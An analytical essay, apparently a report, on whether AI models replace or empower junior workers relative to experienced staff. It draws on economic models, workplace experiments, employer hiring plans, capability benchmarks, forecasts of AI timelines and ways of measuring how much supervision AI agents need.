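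Advanced autonomous AI instead benefits the least knowledgeable workers, because it can answer their questions more cheaply than a human solver can. The losses shift to middling experts, some of whom have to go back to routine work. The pay of someone who can solve 85% of problems, for example, falls from 1.00 to 0.85. This is what Garicano meant when he said AI eventually helps routine workers. If Ide and Talamàs are right, junior staff may be the first to lose from AI but not lose in the long run.

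When AI can only assist, it doesn't compete with workers, and the least knowledgeable people gain more than they would from autonomous AI. People near the top earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because they have no AI agents to supervise and face competition as advisers. Total output is also lower, because some computing power goes unused. A government that required AI to remain an assistant would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output.

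Most products fall between the two extremes. Ide and Talamàs mention Harvey, a legal tool that can review documents but can't argue in court. Advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release while those for executives rose, so Ide and Talamàs suspect that firms have mostly treated AI as a basic co-worker. Many other things changed in the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

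Ide and Talamàs make two assumptions that matter a great deal for junior jobs. The first is that AI agents, like people, ask for help whenever they are stuck, so nobody has to check the rest of their work. If solvers did have to check it, each could supervise fewer agents, and the threat to workers would be smaller. The second is that each person's knowledge is fixed. A real junior is near the bottom of the knowledge scale for only a few years, and might accept lower pay now for an expert's higher pay later, provided that someone still offers the first job.

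### Which jobs a firm gives to AI

Errors are central to the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025). In this original version, workers use AI for problems beyond their own knowledge, so as the AI improves, the firm can hire workers who know less. A revised version from 2026 adds AI that does junior tasks by itself. The firm then hires fewer juniors but expects them to know more instead of less.

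Suppose AI does the easier half of all tasks and gets one in ten wrong. Juniors do the other half, check everything the AI produces and redo its mistakes. Checking takes 0.4 of the time a junior would need to do the task, and redoing a wrong one takes 0.8 of that time. For every 100 hours of junior work before AI, the firm now needs 74 hours, with 50 for the harder tasks, 20 for checking and 4 for corrections.

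Because the firm is paying for fewer hours, it can afford better people. With wages and consultation times that Xu and colleagues use in one graph, the firm raises the share of problems that a junior must be able to solve from 41% to 55%. These better juniors ask fewer questions, so expert hours fall by 24%, almost as much as the 26% fall in junior hours. Under these assumptions, seniors are hardly safer than juniors. The people most clearly excluded are those who meet the old standard but not the new one, likely including many new graduates.

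The firm could instead use AI at the expert level, to answer juniors' questions. Suppose this AI can handle problems up to the middle of the difficulty scale, with the same error rate, and an expert checks the results. The firm keeps all its junior posts and lowers the share of problems that juniors must be able to solve from 41% to 37%. It also needs about 5% more expert time, because juniors who know less need help more often and experts must check the AI-guided work.

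AI can also help people without replacing anyone. It can support juniors with hard problems or help experts answer questions faster. In both cases, the firm keeps its junior posts but expects less knowledge from the people in them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the fall in entry-level employment comes from how firms choose to use AI and is not inevitable. In their model, replacing juniors is not always the most profitable choice. With the numbers above, having AI do half of the junior tasks raises profit from 0.49 to 0.58 of the value of each task. Using AI to halve the time experts spend on each question, before allowing for errors, raises profit by almost exactly the same amount and keeps every junior post. But the two uses require different abilities, and a firm can only choose between them if both work equally well.

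AI might instead affect middle managers most. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* assigns each task to whichever person or AI system is cheaper after allowing for risk, and finds conditions under which the middle of a hierarchy is most exposed. For example, suppose replacing a junior would save $20,000 a year, a middle manager $50,000 and a director $100,000, and the chances that AI could do the job are 90%, 60% and 10%. The expected savings are $18,000, $30,000 and $10,000, so the firm has the most reason to replace the middle manager first. But this model leaves out how people refer unusual problems upwards, which is a large part of middle managers' work.

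### What the argument takes for granted

In all these models, junior work is the easier part of what a firm does, but in practice some juniors get difficult work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers whether they would use AI for particular tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee. On a five-point scale, their willingness was 0.54 points lower for more complex tasks. The study concludes that whether someone is replaceable depends on the work they do, not on seniority alone. The managers also expected AI to reduce hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, which doesn't suggest that employers see seniors as safe. These are intentions and forecasts, and the managers may eventually act differently.

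The argument also assumes that firms hire juniors for their current output. According to the economist Luis Rayo, economies commonly rely on apprenticeships, or something like them, to pass skills from one generation to the next (Kellogg Insight, 2026). An employer who wants a future expert may hire a trainee at a loss.

But AI can make that loss larger. Suppose a trainee costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $50,000. Over two years of training, the firm loses $20,000. If the trained employee is then worth $30,000 a year more than they are paid, the firm recovers its money in eight months. Now suppose a model can do the trainee's work for $20,000 a year, including the cost of checking. The firm won't value that work at more than $20,000, so its loss over the two years grows to $80,000. To break even, it now needs the employee to stay for two years and eight months after training, and many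 will leave before then.

Trainees could make up the difference by accepting lower pay. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices do this when they expect to profit later from what an expert teaches them, but their wages can't fall below zero. In the example above, pay and other costs would have to fall from $60,000 to $30,000 to restore the original bargain. Few graduates with rent to pay could accept that. So an employer's interest in future experts gives juniors some protection, but less as their current work loses value.

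The last assumption is about demand. Garicano's formula shows how many people an expert can support, but not how many teams customers will pay for. In the revised model by Xu and colleagues, the firm's output stays the same, so saving junior hours means fewer junior jobs. The result could be different if the firm cut its prices and attracted more work. With 26% fewer junior hours per task, output would have to grow by about 35% to keep junior employment the same. If AI saved 90% of junior hours, after subtracting the time spent on checks, output would have to grow tenfold.

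Ide and Talamàs assume the opposite, that there is always more work than people and AI agents can do. Nobody becomes unemployed in their main model, but the least knowledgeable workers earn less when AI is basic and autonomous. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

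## The view that models make junior staff worth hiring

An employer can use models to help juniors rather than replace them, and hire fewer experienced people. Juniors are paid less mainly because they know less. If a model supplies the know-how they lack, the employer can pay a beginner's wage for work that once required experience. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) credit David Autor with the suggestion that AI could be "skill-democratizing" in this way. Demand for juniors would then rise relative to demand for experienced staff, the opposite of seniority-biased change.

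### Beginners in customer support

The best evidence for this view comes from a large company that sells business software. From 2020, it gave customer-support agents a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) compared agents who had the tool with those who did not, 5,172 in all. This was not a randomised experiment, because managers decided who got the tool first. However, a small pilot with randomly chosen workers gave similar results.

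Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small drop in quality. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour with the tool, but those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents started at about 1.8 problems per hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the tool, compared with eight to ten months without it.

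The tool was trained on the chats of successful agents, and weaker agents who used it began to write more like stronger ones. It therefore passed on some tacit knowledge, such as which question to ask an angry customer first. This is evidence against theories that AI supplies only textbook knowledge.

Suppose a firm pays a beginner $20 an hour and a veteran $28, and the veteran resolves 2.5 problems an hour with or without the tool. Before the tool arrives, a solved problem costs the firm about $11 from either worker, so it has little reason to prefer one. After two months with the tool, the beginner's cost falls to $8 per problem. The wages are invented, but the example shows why an employer might start to favour people with no experience.

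### Writers and consultants

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time than the other half, and graders who didn't know which group a text came from rated their work 18% higher. Within the ChatGPT group, people with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high grades did not improve. Both saved about ten minutes.

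However, most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no better than those of unedited ChatGPT output. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank partly because neither group was contributing much. An employer could conclude that a beginner is now as good as a veteran at writing press releases, or that it doesn't need either of them. The customer-support agents followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions, so they were still doing much of the work themselves.

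The third experiment randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results three years after the consultants took part. About half of the consultants planned a new shoe's launch in 18 small tasks that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 30% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the top half.

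The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would miss this without guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the guide. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. This makes a junior's work harder to supervise, because a manager can't use clumsy writing as a sign of weak analysis.

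Consultants who were newer to the firm did about as well as their colleagues on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, where the answer depended on noticing something, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, averaged over all three groups.

Only the customer-support study measured how the gains varied with time in the job. The other two mainly compared people by their score on a first task. Their results are about weaker workers, who are not always junior, since an experienced worker may score low on a bad day.

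### What newer studies found

These experiments used models that are far out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand case by itself. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found mixed results on who gains most, but several of them also used older software.

Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong in a business and reply to an email from an imaginary boss, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14. When everyone then answered questions without AI, people who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, so they had not simply left the thinking to the AI, but a gap of 0.20 between the education groups remained. The participants were aged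 25 to 45 and the groups differed in education, so the result is only indirect evidence about junior staff.

A larger experiment gives weaker support. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. The weakest agents gained most, while the best fifth received lower ratings with the assistant and had more customers come back.

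Studies of programmers disagree more sharply. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. But in *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI increased the output of code that developers posted online by 3.6%, and the gains went to experienced developers, with no significant benefit for those early in their careers. A 2025 version of the paper reported that less experienced programmers were more likely to use AI, so lack of use doesn't explain this. The results may differ because of the setting. In a company, someone usually gives a junior developer a well-defined task and reviews the code, while a person working alone on a public project may have neither.

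*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the wider disagreement. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked, or when its output was reliably good. It widened the gap or did harm when users had to decide which advice to accept. For example, when small business owners in Kenya received open-ended advice from an AI assistant, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Participants standing in for early-career workers studied a technical subject with a language model, and those who were good at questioning it and checking its answers gained far more. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained.

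A junior with a model is therefore most useful where the employer has already made sure the model gives good advice. The software company did this by building a tool from its best agents' answers. A firm that gives a new graduate a general chatbot and a vague brief is relying on the graduate's judgement, which is the ability new graduates lack most.

Better models won't necessarily strengthen the case for hiring juniors. They make fewer mistakes that a beginner might miss, but they leave the beginner less to do. If a model raises the value of the earlier $60,000 trainee's work by 36%, from $50,000 to $68,000 a year, the firm makes a profit on someone it used to train at a loss. The profit disappears if the model can do all of this work alone for much less. Whether models help or replace juniors depends largely on how much of the work still needs a person.

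### From higher productivity to more jobs

None of these experiments shows whether employers hired more juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or might look for AI that replaces them. Total employment also depends on how much customers increase their purchases.

The effect can be estimated from two numbers. One is the productivity gain, g. The other is the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a gain of g, the firm needs about g less labour for its existing output. If the price falls by the same percentage, sales rise by e × g. The labour needed therefore changes by about

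(e − 1)g.

Higher productivity creates jobs only if demand is quite sensitive to price. In the customer-support study, productivity rose by 15%. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, sales rise by 7.5% and the firm needs about 7.5% less labour. If e is 1.5, sales rise by 22.5% and the firm needs about 7.5% more labour.

The formula holds only if the price falls as much as productivity rises, which is optimistic. If wages make up only half of the price and other costs stay the same, a 15% gain lowers the price by about 7.5%. The change in labour is then (e/2 − 1)g, so employment grows only if e exceeds 2.

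| Elasticity of demand | Change in labour if the price falls by 15% | Change in labour if the price falls by 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.5% | −11.25% |
| 1 | 0 | −7.5% |
| 1.5 | +7.5% | −3.75% |
| 2 | +15% | 0 |
| 3 | +30% | +7.5% |

These approximations hold for small gains. If productivity doubled and the price halved, labour would fall by about 29% if the elasticity were 0.5 and rise by about 41% if it were 1.5.

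Demand responds to price more for some products than for others. Noy and Zhang suggest that demand for programming could expand massively if programming became cheaper, but are less sure about advertising. A small firm that could never afford its own software might order some at half the price, but a firm that needs one press release a month won't order more just because the price falls.

The gain also has to be in something customers buy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes these developers made by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. A manager who put 180% into the formula would greatly overestimate the effect on jobs, whether that effect was more jobs or fewer.

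Junior jobs could also grow while total employment falls. Suppose a support centre has 100 beginners who each resolve 1.8 problems an hour and 100 veterans who each resolve 2.5, for a total of 430. If a tool raises the beginners to 2.5 and demand doesn't change, the centre needs only 172 people. It could dismiss 28 beginners, let 28 veterans leave without replacing them, or gradually replace veterans with beginners until all 172 staff are beginners. At the wages used earlier, the last option is the cheapest.

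Replacing veterans with juniors who use the tool is also risky, because veterans handle problems the tool can't and notice when its suggestions are wrong. Noy and Zhang ask whether advertising is best produced by one senior manager directing ChatGPT or by ten juniors who write the prompts and edit the results. The answer could differ by occupation, and it matters as much for junior hiring as the elasticity does.

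### Employers who plan to hire more beginners

Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) describes an October report by AMS, a recruitment business owned by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which 81% of firms planned to increase early-career hiring over the next two years. Susan Major, who runs AMS's early-careers work, said that entry-level hiring brings in new skills and builds the talent that firms will rely on later. AMS has a commercial interest in this message. About half of the respondents also didn't know how their entry-level roles would change, so many of the plans can't be based on a clear idea of what a junior with a model will do.

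Results from other surveys are mixed. In *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles*, Hale (2026) reports that 94% of human-resources leaders expected AI to create new entry-level roles, mostly in managing and supervising AI. The managers surveyed for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* were less hopeful.

The best-known case is IBM, which said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). IBM therefore rewrote the jobs. Junior software engineers, for example, spend less time on routine code and more with customers, according to Fortune (2026).

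LaMoreaux's main reason for hiring beginners was to secure a future supply of experienced staff. In IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, LaMoreaux warns that without new recruits "the well simply dries up" within three to five years. Major's reason was similar. A firm could accept both arguments even if AI did nothing for a beginner's productivity today, so they provide little support for the claim that a junior with a model can already replace someone experienced.

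It is hard to tell whether IBM carried out its plan, because the company declined to disclose hiring figures. Constantz reported this in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*. Tripling could mean going from 200 recruits to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. In September 2026, IBM's finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, said that the company had gained $4.5 billion from higher productivity over three years. Knight (2026) reports in *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* that IBM treats such gains as money to reinvest in growth and in its employees. A firm that expects demand to grow behaves this way, but the reinvestment doesn't show how many beginners IBM hired.

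Other companies' announcements are also hard to check. According to IBM's article, the consultancy McKinsey planned to increase North American hiring by 12% in 2026, but that figure is not limited to juniors. The article also cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. Their answers are about hiring that has already happened, but they are still self-reported.

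Recorded hiring looks less encouraging than the plans in AMS's survey. The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) appeared nine days before the report on that survey, and payroll data show falling employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, although economists dispute the cause. The AMS plans cover the next two years, so employers may still carry them out. But a firm can easily announce a recruitment plan and then drop it once a model can do the work.

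## The view that models are outgrowing junior work

In November 2024, eighteen months after comparing language models to interns, Mollick wrote that the analogy made people use the models "in very constrained ways". Mollick described the leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, as "likely much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder". The article suggested treating a model as a new coworker who has endless patience, forgets everything between conversations, and comes highly recommended, although nobody is sure what the coworker can do. A manager can ask a model for fifteen ways to finish one sentence, a request few would make of an intern, and keep the best.

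Some people expect models to move on from beginners' work to the work of experienced staff. If they are right, a law firm that stops hiring trainees and relies on its senior lawyers has prepared for the wrong change. In most of the earlier arguments, senior staff are safe because models lack depth, so they would lose that protection if models gained it. In Ide and Talamàs's economic model, for example, more capable autonomous AI shifts the losses from the least knowledgeable workers to middling experts.

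Retraining might not protect experienced workers for long either. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people moved into. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that AI might be able to do workers' next jobs too, because developers are trying to give it general abilities. A system that could do all of today's remote work could probably also do new kinds of work as they appeared.

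Mollick's own use of AI has changed in this direction. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), he describes giving Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions for a set of charts. In minutes, the model and the agents it directed did research and design that would have taken him hours. It also found that he had miscounted the months in his title. But *Co-Existence* (2026), a book Mollick published the same day, describes AI as "sometimes, but not always, better than you".

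GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, shows the same trend. When OpenAI first published it, judges preferred the human professional's work on most tasks, but GPT-5.2 later tied or won on 72% of all tasks. Mollick calculates that at this success rate, an expert would save an average of three hours on a seven-hour task, even after writing the request, spending an hour checking the output and redoing failed work. The tasks are ones that experienced people do, but someone else had already decided what each task was.

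### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI still uses the word "intern", but the word now describes a system's position under a supervisor rather than its level of skill. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had succeeded. By "intern" it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks for a human supervisor, even tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days and that few human interns could do at all.

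OpenAI set this target, wrote the definition and graded the result, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. The figures OpenAI published with it are more useful.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. It means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, including agents that run simultaneously and agents that other agents start. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every human day, but running time and output can differ. Four agents that run for 6.2 hours each reach the same total whether they finish four experiments or keep repeating one mistake. An hour of agent time can also produce more than an hour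 of human work, so the figure could overstate or understate output.

Unlike the free interns of 2023, these agents are expensive. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, which would pay for a junior employee in most professions. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 a day.

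OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. A junior employee given a day's work would probably need help at least once too. The figure counts answering a quick question the same as rescuing a failing project, so it doesn't show how much supervision agents need.

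High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August. OpenAI sorted that output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring grew a lot by August. Planning's share was small partly because OpenAI counted tokens, and a one-page plan can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release systems.

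The best sign that agents are doing more than junior work is the decline of office hours at OpenAI, which several teams held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers now ask agents questions they used to take to specialists. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

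### Whole freelance projects

OpenAI's figures come from a company full of AI experts who work mostly in code. The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers they recruited through Upwork. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, the researchers had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

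An AI agent receives the written brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the agent's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects made up 1.2% of the total price, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Across all agents, 46% of submissions were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included logos, sound effects for a video game and interactive charts.

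By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists 17.9% for the previous version (Fable 5.1), 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index compares models with experienced professionals in their own fields, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that a model works like a poor intern. Nobody has published an intern's score, but a student who had to animate a product video, draw up plans for a house and build a web game would probably fail at most of these tasks. The index therefore supports the view that models have passed junior level in many fields, even though the best model still fails more often than it succeeds.

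Even a model that usually fails can take work from experienced people. Suppose a client with a $200 project tries the model first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. If the model succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client pays the freelancer in the other 58.7% of cases, for an average of $117 plus the cost of running the model and checking its work. Checking may take the client longer than the roughly 11 minutes per project that the index's judges spent, because the client would not have a professional's finished version for comparison, as the judges did.

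The index also leaves out a lot of ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, because they could not test these in a standard way. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An agent that succeeded at all of them might still be unable to run a meeting or find out what a vague client wants.

### Expert calculations and a famous proof

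Models do far better at some work that almost nobody can do. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human help, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions.

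The agent failed only one problem, in which it had to work backwards from a given curve to an equation that would produce it. The solution involved reading the question's terms loosely, and no other model found it either.

The test also shows how much broader models' abilities are than any person's. Its 50 problems include one on black holes, one on exotic phases of matter and one on air or water flowing over a flat plate. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

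AI agents have also solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that they don't, because the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. A computer can check the proof line by line.

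The physics problems were closer to junior work than their difficulty suggests. Many were variations on a calculation from a recent paper, such as repeating it with four dimensions of spacetime instead of five. Supervisors often give such exercises to graduate students who are starting research. Chandra and colleagues write that it no longer makes sense to assign these exercises for the sake of the answer. In this field, a model can exceed a student's abilities and still do a student's job, while the professor still chooses the problems.

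Chandra and colleagues found agents weakest at choosing problems. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist looks for a related one that is easier and just as interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are bad at changing direction this way, and when asked for new problems, they concentrate on details that a person would find dull. The researchers describe this as an impression from their own work, not a measurement.

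### How one model can succeed and fail

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the physics problems and 20.8% on the freelance projects. Both kinds of task take a skilled person roughly a day, so the length of the work can't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is how clearly people specified the work. One physicist asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid material. Chandra and colleagues added the properties of the material, the particle's mass and speed, and the format of the answer. They needed these details to grade the answers automatically, but the details also removed most of the doubt about what the question meant. Nobody can specify a good-looking website that precisely. Mazeika and colleagues tried judging projects with detailed checklists, but found that a submission could meet the listed requirements and still fall short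 of professional standards.

The physics answers were also easier to check, because an agent can put its solution back into the equations and see whether the numbers agree. Many of the agents that failed on freelance projects in 2025 could not detect their own errors, especially when checking the work meant walking through a virtual building or playing a game. Easy checking also makes it practical to try many times. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof per attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a 99.3% chance of finding one, and a proof checker can discard the failures, whereas a person would have to watch 500 versions of a promotional video.

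Models also depend on context. Physicists publish most of what a newcomer to a problem needs to know, and models have absorbed much of it. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems even without access to the web. But a client's taste and a firm's habits are mostly unpublished. Missing context explains little of the failure on the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief contained enough information to complete the project. It would matter more in an office where the brief is one line in an email.

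Finally, a freelance project has many parts that must all be right. Suppose a video has 50 parts, from its length to its file format, and errors in them are independent. A model that gets each part right 98% of the time will deliver an acceptable video only 36% of the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it has to get each part right 99.8% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows how a score can rise quickly. If every project had 50 parts, a model that got 96.6% of parts right would score about 17.9%, like Fable 5.1, and one that got 98.2% right would score about 41%, like Fable 5.2. Roughly halving the small mistakes would more than double the score. Real projects don't all have 50 parts, and one mistake often causes others, but a model with a low score can still be close to succeeding.

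In software too, the length of task a model can complete depends on the reliability required. Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the horizon will be years or even decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%.

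An accumulation of small mistakes can't fully explain that gap. If a model failed at a constant rate over time, its 90% horizon would be about 15% of its 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of two years would imply a 90% horizon of more than three months. If the true figure is a few days, the model must be failing some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length, and this uneven ability makes it hard to supervise.

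### When experienced staff could be affected

Forecasts of how soon these limits will disappear differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect rapid change. They work with the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026, they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

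Lifland and colleagues start with AI research because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, even in their fastest forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt any would change their main conclusions.

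A larger panel expects much slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when an AI system will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

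The two milestones are similar enough that this is a real disagreement. The panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds. At least one of its short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 80% reliability, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

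However, rapid progress in software is weaker evidence about jobs where results are harder to check. The faster forecast also relies heavily on an estimate of progress at one company, and it changed a lot in three months. In August, the forecaster behind it who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The disagreement matters for hiring. A trainee who starts at the end of 2026 and takes three years to become fully useful will be ready at the end of 2029. AI may already be able to do all office work by then if the faster forecast is right, but under the slower one the employer could get two more decades of experienced work from that person.

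### Measuring the need for supervision

Longer time horizons alone won't show that models can work without supervisors. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A model might complete year-long projects and still need someone to choose which projects to start.

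The number of interventions is a more direct measure. If OpenAI's agents needed help on only one in a hundred successful day-long tasks, instead of more than half, a researcher could direct many more agents. The count would have to separate routine approvals from corrections and include failed tasks, since a supervisor might have saved some of them.

It also matters whether a model flags its own failures. Suppose one model gets 90 tasks in 100 right but flags none of its failures, while a second gets 80 right and flags 19 of its 20 failures. A supervisor who checks only flagged work would miss ten errors from the first model and one from the second. The second model therefore needs less supervision, provided somebody can redo the 19 tasks it flags, but a test that measures only the share of correct answers would rank it lower.

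Existing tests are also too small to show that a model's work doesn't need checking. The Remote Labor Index scores models on 230 projects. Passing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model fails on less than about 1.3% of similar projects. That would be good enough for cheap logos, but an accounting firm with 10,000 clients could still send out about 130 bad tax returns.

The most informative test would compare a model's work with and without a human reviewer, because supervision can continue after it has stopped improving the results. Mollick described a study in which doctors who used GPT-4 diagnosed patients no better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Some doctors overruled correct answers, and many typed in narrow questions, as they would with a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case history. Better training might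 have made them useful supervisors. A firm could test its own reviewers by sending out a random half of the model's low-stakes drafts unreviewed and counting the errors that customers find in each half.

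## Which entry-level tasks employers hand over

Job titles are a poor guide to what employers will automate first, because a model can solve a physics problem that would take an expert a day and still fail to make a short promotional video. One junior accountant may spend the week matching invoices to payments, while another with the same title finds out why a client's stock has gone missing. A model that can match invoices puts only the first accountant's job at risk.

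### When handing over a task pays

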